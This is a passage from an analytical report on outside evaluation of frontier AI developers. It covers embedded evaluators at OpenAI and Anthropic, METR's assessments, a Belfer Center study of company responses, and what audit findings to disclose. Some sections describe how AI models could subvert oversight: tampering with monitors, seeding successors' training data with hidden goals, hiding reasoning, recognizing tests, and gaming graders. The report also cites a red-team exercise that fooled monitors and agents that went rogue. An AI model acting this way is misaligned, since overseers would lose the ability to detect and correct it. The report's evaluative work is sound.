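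| Conversations with employees | Part of Anthropic's general plan for embedded evaluators | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No right to interviews among the terms Transluce lists |
| Who receives the findings | The public | The public, in two reports | The public, with a complete version for the Safety and Security Committee |

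These terms are much better than the ones evaluators used to accept. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required an assessor to submit any publication for written approval. They also made the agreement's terms confidential, so an assessor might have been unable to explain what it had agreed not to say. Jurkovic and colleagues did their review at Anthropic under older terms that let the company veto all of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

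The new redaction rights are still broad. EconoTimes describes preset categories of sensitive information that Anthropic can redact, whereas METR's November report describes a right to redact "any non-public information". Both descriptions may be accurate if the categories are broad enough. Either way, Anthropic decides what to redact, and an evaluator that disagrees can only tell readers that something important is missing.

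The restriction on publicly reporting about internal models is serious for Transluce, given the risks that arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests miss an internal model's deceptive behavior, the Safety and Security Committee would learn about it, but the public report could discuss only released models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also explains how Transluce can raise disputes about access or redactions. Transluce starts with its contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly.

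Another rule covers what Apollo learns in conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the training team restarted a run after a model tried to switch off a monitor. Apollo may look for evidence of the restart in the training records and, if it finds any, can publish the finding, subject to redactions. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

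Such a rule makes sense because employees can be wrong or repeat a rumor about another team, and a published report would make the mistake look official. But a request for confirmation also reveals to the company what somebody said. If only three employees knew about the restart, managers could easily guess who had talked. An engineer who understands this may decide to say nothing, so it would help if evaluators could check a story in the company's records before they had to ask about it. This is one reason broad access to documents matters even to an evaluator who learns mainly from people.

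### How Apollo assesses a claim

Apollo's pilot is built around specific claims instead of a general question about whether OpenAI's models are safe. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not incentivize subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

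"Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors aligned or under control. For example, a model might tamper with a monitor, or add examples to its successor's training data that would give the successor the same hidden goals.

Under this approach, the evaluator states the claim before collecting evidence, so neither side can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one later. The claim determines what access the evaluator needs, and if the company refuses that access, the evaluator states this as a limit on the conclusion. The report gives the methods and the unanswered questions along with the verdict. Apollo Research calls its right to explain such conditions and limits publicly "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

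To assess the claim about training, Apollo needs to know what the model earned rewards for. If the grading software checked whether a final report looked complete but never opened the log files, a model that hid its failures would have scored better than one that admitted them. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what users ask for. Apollo can look for such rewards in the training data, and the records of changes to training should show what OpenAI did when it noticed a problem. But a training run contains far more material than six people can read, so they could miss some bad incentives.

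The claim about evaluations and red teaming depends on how strong the attempts were. After three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo couldn't tell whether the model behaved well because of its goals or because it suspected it was in a test. Four months should allow for better tests and comparisons with earlier checkpoints, though more time alone won't stop a model from recognizing a test.

Internal use of models provides evidence from situations that aren't tests. OpenAI's monitors flag suspicious behavior, and Apollo can examine the flagged cases. If nothing is flagged, the models may have attempted nothing suspicious, or the monitors may have missed it. Suppose the models made three attempts. If the monitors caught nine in ten attempts, independently of each other, the chance of missing all three would be one in a thousand. If they caught only three in ten, it would be about one in three. The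 misses might not be independent, because a model that has found one way around a monitor can use it again.

The claim about detectability is therefore the most important of the four. A clean record from tests and internal use is strong evidence if the reasoning behind subversion would be easy to detect, but it means little if models can plan subversion without any visible sign. Detectability is also the hardest claim to establish, since it covers behavior that may not have happened yet. Evaluators can instruct a model to hide its plans and see whether the monitors detect them, but a model with its own reasons to hide its plans might do so differently.

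Apollo will report on training incentives first and cover the other three claims in a second report. Even if all four claims held, they would cover only the selected models and would not address theft of the weights or misuse by customers. This narrow scope is acceptable because it makes the conclusions precise enough that a reader who disagrees with Apollo will know which claim to dispute and what evidence would settle it.

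### Capture through familiarity

An evaluator who spends months in a company's office may start to see things as the company does. Edwards called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, have drinks with the staff on Friday nights, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

Outside evaluators seem to be in real danger of losing their independence when they work closely with a company, partly because this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An evaluator who likes an engineer may accept a verbal explanation that should have led to another test. Evaluators may also absorb the company's idea of what is normal. If every team postpones the same safety check, an evaluator who is shocked by this in the first week may no longer notice it by the tenth.

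But evaluators can also lose some independence without sharing an office with the company. METR was unusually frank about this in its early 2026 assessment of four companies. It explained that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgments. It let any company leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that worked entirely by email would face the same pressure if a company could deny it access for being difficult.

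Keeping evaluators away from staff would also defeat much of the purpose of embedding them. Chiodo himself argues that auditors need access to people above all. The sensible response to this tension is to allow the contact but limit its effects.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. These examiners show that outsiders can do serious work inside a company. Unlike METR's team, though, they work for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank can't make them leave.

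OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which should make it harder for evaluators to use the assignment to get a job at the company. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable, although a company could stretch those grounds to exclude a persistent critic.

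Evaluators can take their own precautions to keep friendships with company staff from biasing their conclusions. They could rotate staff, have colleagues who have never visited the company review the evidence and draft the conclusions, and write down in advance which results would count as bad news. None of this would be expensive. Short pilots also reduce the risk, but six weeks is barely enough time to learn how a company works, so keeping pilots short is a poor substitute for the other measures.

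### Access short of the pledge

OpenAI's programme does not give evaluators the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

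Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This could easily deter the people an evaluator would most like to hear from, because someone worried about a project may not want to start by notifying the company.

The dismissals in October make that problem worse. In their letter, Korbak and others whom OpenAI fired write that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only one side of the dispute over why they were fired, but employees can become more careful about what they tell an evaluator without knowing who was right. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November programme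 unacceptable.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

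Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he insists that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right. A company can reasonably begin with narrow assessments, especially when it has to protect secrets and work out new procedures. It should then describe them as a first step towards the pledge and say when it expects to fulfil the rest.

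The shortfall matters more for some claims than for others. Transluce can learn a lot about the quality of selected alignment tests without reading Slack. But the word "selected" appears often in these agreements, and an evaluator can't tell from a selection what the company left out. For a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", an engineer's message mentioning something odd might be more informative than another thousand transcripts. Apollo could partly make up for the shortfall if it could choose at random which internal deployments to examine, so that OpenAI would not know in advance where it would look.

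### Findings that bind nobody

An embedded evaluator can find a serious problem and describe it accurately without the company changing course. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify but don't reduce it. Transluce can take disputes about its working conditions to OpenAI's board committee, but the terms it lists don't oblige OpenAI to fix anything or to delay a decision until the assessment is complete.

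External auditors of company accounts are in a somewhat similar position to outside AI evaluators. They don't run the business, and their power comes mainly from what others do with their opinion. Lenders may refuse to lend, and regulators may investigate. Readers of an AI evaluation have fewer established ways to respond, but they can still press for new rules. NPR reports that some people in the field called for new regulation in response to METR's November findings about faster AI research at Anthropic.

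Giving a private evaluator a veto also has drawbacks. A company that had to obey its evaluator would try much harder to choose a friendly one. The evaluator might become cautious about raising tentative concerns if each one could stop a launch. The company could also blame the evaluator when an approved model caused harm, and a six-person nonprofit shouldn't carry that responsibility alone.

A duty to respond would avoid most of these problems. Before a major training run or release, the company would have to answer each serious finding in writing, say what it had changed, and explain why it had rejected any recommendation. The evaluator would send the full findings to managers and the board committee at the same time, so that directors could compare them with the company's answers. OpenAI has already published such answers to outside recommendations on gpt-oss, so the practice is feasible.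 The duty would leave the decision with the company but make it much harder to ignore a finding by accident, or to claim afterwards that nobody had raised it.

Anything stronger would probably need a public authority that could order a company to act. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

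## What have outside assessments found, and did companies act on them?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR called its access to the company's internal data "unprecedented", so the assessment is a fair test of how much an evaluator can learn and how much readers can then check.

### AI research at Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR asked whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster and how much of any speedup was due to AI. If AI helps to build better AI, the gains may compound, which would leave the company less time to find problems in one model before it starts using the next.

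METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. They also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, computing power, staff numbers, employee surveys and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR controlled the methods and conclusions. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

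According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It had to rely on Anthropic's own test scores, so if Anthropic had run a benchmark badly, the error could have carried over into METR's figures.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, the kind that a program or another model can grade. METR said that a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that its expectations biased the result.

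#### Where the figure comes from

The public evidence is mainly a benchmark trend. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of difficulty scale affects the estimate more. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, then 60 a year later and 80 a year after that. If the tasks get harder in even steps, the model improved twice as fast in the second year. But if 20 of the tasks are almost equally hard, a model improving at a steady pace could start solving them all at about the same time. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged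 from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of models also affects the result. METR included models that Anthropic had never released as well as public ones, dating each unreleased model from the day when most employees could use it. These made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump with Claude Mythos, which someone could argue for from the public models alone. Mowshowitz reports that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

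The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later increase look bigger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined trend a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

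#### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's models were improving faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of improvement has doubled, a simple reading of that guess is that without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

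In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the polls don't contradict its estimate. For example, if a project's time is split evenly between staff work and waiting for training runs, and only the staff work becomes 12 times faster, the project takes about 54% as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times faster overall.

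METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. This is probably the most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to act, and one of the hardest to check.

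### What readers can check

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that this table and notes elsewhere in the report covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the missing evidence was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers can therefore find out roughly where the gaps are, but they have very different amounts of evidence for each conclusion:

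| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The trend, its confidence interval and the effect of other assumptions | Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models |
| Models are improving about twice as fast overall on well-specified tasks | The benchmark trend and some remarks from staff | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
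| Growth in training compute isn't the cause | METR's statement that it is confident | Anthropic's internal computing records |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the increase | Remarks from staff and the informal polls | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations |
| There is no obvious bottleneck ahead | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

The visible evidence suggests that Anthropic's benchmark scores have probably been rising faster. A doubling of the pace is well within the plausible range, but so is an increase of 10%. METR's reasons for settling on "about twice" are largely hidden, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

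Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive.

Publishing everything might not settle the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes a second opinion more valuable. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, because it has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument applies well to the 80% figure, which is a small team's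 guess. If Anthropic won't publish the evidence, it could at least let a second evaluator study the same records and make its own estimate before seeing METR's.

### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The review covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR could, without contradiction, judge the models' risk low and still think they might have crossed the early-warning threshold, because that threshold should be reached before the risk becomes high.

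Cotra went further than the review, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Cotra based this on METR's assessment and the policy's wording.

The public risk report disclosed a lot. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. But the public report stated more firmly than the private version that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one indicator, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR judged that the public report understated the speed-up.

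METR's November estimate and the August statement measure different things, so the estimate doesn't prove the statement false. The August figure compares the speed of research with what it would have been without AI. The November figure compares how fast the models are improving with how fast they improved in an earlier period, when AI was already giving some help. Either figure could be above two while the other was below it.

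METR based its criticism of the wording on Anthropic's private numbers, so the criticism doesn't depend on this comparison. An estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty gives almost no reason to prefer "below two" to "above two".

### How METR works with companies

METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations, but it acknowledges that these companies have given it access to and free use of their models, some of which it uses for other research.

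In October 2026, METR published its approach to risk assessment, the basis for its right to tell readers whether a company redacted anything and whether it mattered. METR's reports from 2026 show how much the answers can vary:

| Report | The company's power over publication | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Each company approved the use of its non-public evidence | Apart from the exceptions it noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions |
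| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic could veto or redact any of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after its feedback |
| Assessment of AI research, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review of the automated research section, November | The same | The review describes all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

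These statements are useful because a redaction could hide a trivial detail or the main reason for a conclusion. Without METR's statement, a reader of the November assessment might have assumed that the benchmark trend was the whole case. But METR is again the one judging whether a redaction is "important", and only METR and the company can see what is missing.

METR can sometimes also judge the redactions in a company's own document. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted report from Anthropic. METR summarised the company's argument and the redactions in the public version, and found the evidence generally clear.

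### The Frontier Risk Report

The assessments above cover one company, but METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR studied the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. METR tested internal models, could read their written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents.

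METR grouped its six main findings under means (the harm agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's defenses would let them). This structure is sensible because a company may be safe on one count and not on another. For example, an agent with bad intentions may be too closely watched to act on them.

The most concrete evidence about opportunity came from the METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems. The researcher posed as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026). But a human attacker can plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the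 models of the time.

That conclusion is reassuring only as long as models have to write out their plans in a form monitors can understand. A model that could plan an attack without doing so would be in much the same position as the researcher. The result is therefore a good reason to keep models' reasoning readable, but it gives little reason to be relaxed about the monitors. METR has since published a similar exercise on OpenAI's monitoring systems.

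METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved what non-public evidence could appear in the joint report. This probably helped get four competitors into the same study. It also meant each company could learn about its own weaknesses in more detail than the public could. METR avoided inviting comparisons, so the joint report would be little help to a customer who wanted to know which of the four had the weakest controls.

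The study ended in mid-March, about four months before the Hugging Face attack. By then, nobody could safely assume that its findings about the early spring models still applied.

### Did the companies change anything?

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

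METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. The lack of such reports is useful evidence because the model is on public sale, but it would be much weaker evidence if only Anthropic's employees could use the model.

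METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. By August, Anthropic was publicly discussing how much AI was speeding up its research, the issue METR had said was missing. METR may have influenced this, but the models had also become much better in those months, and Anthropic might have raised the subject anyway.

#### The Belfer Center study

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for company responses to 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, appeared on 18 November 2026.

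The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that a test had found a possible safety hazard, by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks, in an identifiable model or developer. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted only responses that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the evaluation.

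They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Only 25 findings, about one in seven, passed the test.

Companies may have acted on some of the other 154 findings too. A company may fix a problem without saying so, especially if describing the fix would help attackers, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders who showed that it was needed. If companies had fixed 56% of the problems but publicly credited the evaluation for only a quarter of those fixes, the study would have found responses to 14% of the findings, as it did. The public record doesn't show whether the true rate is close to 14% or much higher.

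The study could also understate the influence of outside evaluators in other ways. It starts from published reports, so it leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and companies fixed before release. Companies had only a few months to respond visibly to findings from the summer of 2026. A company may also be more careful because it knows that outsiders will test its model, and no count of responses to findings can measure that. The count may also exclude corrected risk reports, such as the one METR expected after its February review, because the study's examples are all changes to models, safeguards or access.

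The count could also overstate influence. A company might credit an outside evaluator for a change it had already planned, since this takes no extra work and makes the company look responsive. A documented safeguard may not work, and what counts as "proportionate" is partly a matter of opinion. Companies that can veto a review may be more willing to publish findings they are ready to answer, which would make the published findings look better than the unpublished ones.

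The errors that understate the influence of outside assessments seem larger to me than the ones that overstate it, because companies can easily stay silent about a fix and often find it convenient to do so.

Customers and regulators have to rely on what is documented, and most of the serious findings have no documented fix.

Governments had a similar record. The study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Follow-up may be the easiest of these to start with. An evaluator could repeat its original test on the next version of a model and report whether the problem was still there, even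 if the company never said what it had changed.

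## What should be disclosed, and to whom?

A company could publish everything its auditors see, or keep all of it secret. Both policies would fail.

Full publication would give attackers working exploits and competitors the company's training methods. It would probably also make the evidence worse, because staff who expect strangers to read their doubts about a model may stop writing them down. Most readers couldn't use the material anyway, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues don't think transparency alone can produce well-founded trust.

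If AI companies disclose nothing, outsiders can't tell the careful ones from the careless ones. In theory, voluntary disclosure would solve this through what economists call unravelling, but only if companies have no innocent reason to stay silent. In that process, the company with the best results publishes them, which makes readers suspect the silent ones, so the company with the next-best results publishes too, and so on until only the worst has anything to hide. AI developers have several innocent reasons for silence. Readers can't distinguish a company guarding a trade secret from one hiding a bad result, so neither loses much by staying silent.

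### Who needs what

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. But that last group includes customers, researchers and competitors, who need quite different things. The table gives one reasonable allocation, with the most contested cells in italics.

| | Conclusions | Methods | Test results | Dangerous details | Security weaknesses | Training methods | Incidents |
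|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | All | Outline | *Main scores* | None | After repair | None | *Summary* |
| Regulator | All | All | All | *On request* | Severity and repair dates | *On request* | All, with logs |
| Security agencies | All | All | All | All | All | None | Attacks and thefts |
| Other developers | All | Outline | Main scores | None | *Flaws they share* | *Only what a safety agreement requires* | Causes |
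| Business customers | All | All that apply to their product | All for their product | None | *Those they can guard against* | None | Those that affect them |
| Outside researchers | All | All except live test questions | *Transcripts without live questions* | *Vetted specialists only* | After repair | Outline | Summary and causes |
| The company's board | All | Outline | All that bear on a decision | Outline | Severity and repair dates | Outline | All |

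The reasons for most of the contested cells are short:

- Test results for the public: a score just below a danger threshold may embarrass the company, but without scores nobody outside can see the margin shrinking from one model to the next.
- Dangerous details for regulators: an official checking a claim about biological weapons may need to read some of the model's answers, but every stored copy is one more for somebody to steal. Reading them on the company's premises avoids the extra copy.
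- Training methods for regulators: officials can't check a claim about what training rewarded without the training records. A leak, or a freedom-of-information request, could pass those records to competitors, so officials should ask for them only when a claim depends on them.
- Security weaknesses for other developers: two companies that run the same faulty software need the same warning. A competitor has no honest use for a weakness in somebody else's network.
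- Security weaknesses for customers: telling thousands of customers about an open flaw more or less tells the attackers too. It is worth doing when customers can protect themselves, for example by switching off a tool until the repair is ready.
- Test results for researchers: transcripts let researchers find scoring mistakes, but they also expose the test questions.
- Dangerous details for researchers: somebody has to judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work, but a handful of vetted specialists can do that.

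Developers normally have no reason to tell each other their training methods, and competition law may discourage it, but safety agreements between them give them a reason to share some details. For example, if several companies agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read, each has to reveal enough about its designs for the others to believe it is complying. Balesni worked on commitments of this kind at OpenAI, and Korbak and colleagues write that the effort could succeed only through extensive communication with people outside the company.

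Disclosure of incidents causes the most public argument. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for the logs of the security incidents it had disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and the outside investigations. In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office (2026) called that response insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs.

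OpenAI could defend its refusal to publish the raw logs of the break-in, because they may contain passwords and details of the victims' systems. But a September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the rogue operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged, and that the company may have limited the independent audit. Nobody can settle either question from a summary the company wrote. The logs should therefore go to someone who can read them in private and has the power to demand them, for example by subpoena. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October.

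The mere fact that an incident happened rarely needs to be kept secret for long. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and according to Nolan, the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

### Testing the reasons for withholding

The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold harmful instructions written by a model, but a poor reason to withhold its test scores. If a model explains how to make a virus more infectious, publishing the explanation could help an attacker, and fixing the model later would not undo that. Publishing that the model scored 60% on a virology test would help an attacker very little. The score might point them towards the most capable model, but they could probably identify it by trying a few.

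Of the reasons to withhold information, the risk of helping competitors is the easiest to overuse, because almost any fact about a leading model will interest a rival. A detailed training method could save a competitor months. Results are less useful, although knowing that an approach worked helps a competitor decide where to look. Companies can sometimes publish more than they usually do without much harm. In November, OpenAI released data on changes over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz called this "an excellent sign".

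Commercial secrets also lose value with age. If better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, a competitor that copied a two-year-old method would need roughly eight times as much computing power as a company using the newest one. So a company could release much of its redacted evidence after a delay with little commercial harm. The release would come too late to affect the original decision, but others could use it to check the auditor's judgment and decide how far to trust the next report.

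Timing matters even more for security information. A company should keep a weakness secret until it has fixed it, but usually has little reason to afterwards. It can nearly always publish how well its defences work, as long as it leaves out the settings. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack against its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Attackers can't use this result, and a company could publish the monitors' false alarm rate just as safely. Readers can't learn much from the result without that rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the attack.

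Legal privilege protects confidential advice between a company and its lawyers, so that the company can find out whether it broke the law without creating evidence against itself. This is worth protecting, but privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. If an agent broke into a server, the company can't make that fact privileged by discussing it with lawyers. A company can, however, have its lawyers commission the whole investigation and then try to keep the report confidential, as Capital One did without success. An auditor can get around this by asking the engineers for a separate account of what happened, with no legal analysis in it. The auditor should also be careful about reading the lawyers' advice, since a company that shows privileged material to an outsider may lose the privilege.

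### What a reader can learn from a redaction

A redacted paragraph is itself evidence about a model's risk, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often the company redacts when the risk is high and when it is low. Suppose a reader thinks, before opening a report, that there is a 20% chance the risk is high. Suppose also that the company redacts something important in 90% of its reports when the risk is high and in 50% when it is low.

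Out of 100 such reports, 20 would concern high risks and 80 would concern low ones. The company would redact 18 of the 20 and 40 of the 80, or 58 in total. Since 18 of those 58 concern high risks, a redaction raises the chance of high risk from 20% to about 31%. Only two of the 42 unredacted reports concern high risks, so the absence of a redaction lowers the chance to about 5%.

| Redacts when risk is high | Redacts when risk is low | Chance of high risk after a redaction | Chance of high risk without one |
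|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 9% | 5% | 31% | 19% |

After a redaction, only the ratio between the two redaction rates affects the reader's estimate. A company that redacts rarely, but 1.8 times as often when the risk is high, leaves the reader with the same 31% estimate. But its unredacted reports are much less reassuring, because it would have left most high-risk reports unredacted too.

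Some agreements now forbid a company to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. If this ban worked perfectly and nothing else differed between high-risk and low-risk cases, the company would redact equally often in both. A redaction would then leave the reader's estimate of the probability that the risk is high at 20%. Redactions would no longer serve as a warning, but the reader would see the unfavorable finding itself, which is far more useful. Suppose the auditor concludes that the risk is high in 80% of cases where it really is, and in 10% of cases where it isn't. A published conclusion of "high" would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 67%, and a conclusion of "low" would reduce it to about 5%.

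The ban on removing information because it is unflattering is hard to enforce, since a company can usually think of another reason to remove it. A better test is whether the company would have removed the same kind of information if the result had been good. For example, a company that published its score on a benchmark when the score was good can't very convincingly call a later, worse score on the same benchmark a trade secret.

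Even an honest company might redact more when the risk is high, since a more dangerous model has more details that would be dangerous to disclose. So readers couldn't conclude that a company was cheating just because it redacted high-risk reports more often.

The ban also protects findings better than the evidence behind them, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic illustrates. Readers can't make any of these inferences unless they know that something was redacted. An evaluator's right to mark redactions and say whether they affect the conclusions therefore seems at least as valuable as the ban, and the best agreements include both.

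### What a published report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want all audit reports to follow one standard structure. The audited company would first get a formal chance to correct factual errors, but would have no influence over the conclusions.

Audit cards, which Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, would state who the auditors were, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference and who could review the result. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest or their level of access to the model.

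STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published the same year, covers individual tests, beginning with those for chemical and biological dangers. A developer following it explains which threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and scored, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how humans or other systems performed, and what the developer concluded.

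Without these details, a system card could accurately report the 60% score on a virology test and still leave readers unable to judge the risk. The score is fairly reassuring if experts average 85%, but alarming if they average 30%. If the model refused a quarter of the questions, it got 80% of the rest right, and someone who removed the refusals might get much more help from it than the headline figure implies. And if the developer chose its danger threshold only after seeing the result, its statement that the model fell below the threshold means almost nothing.

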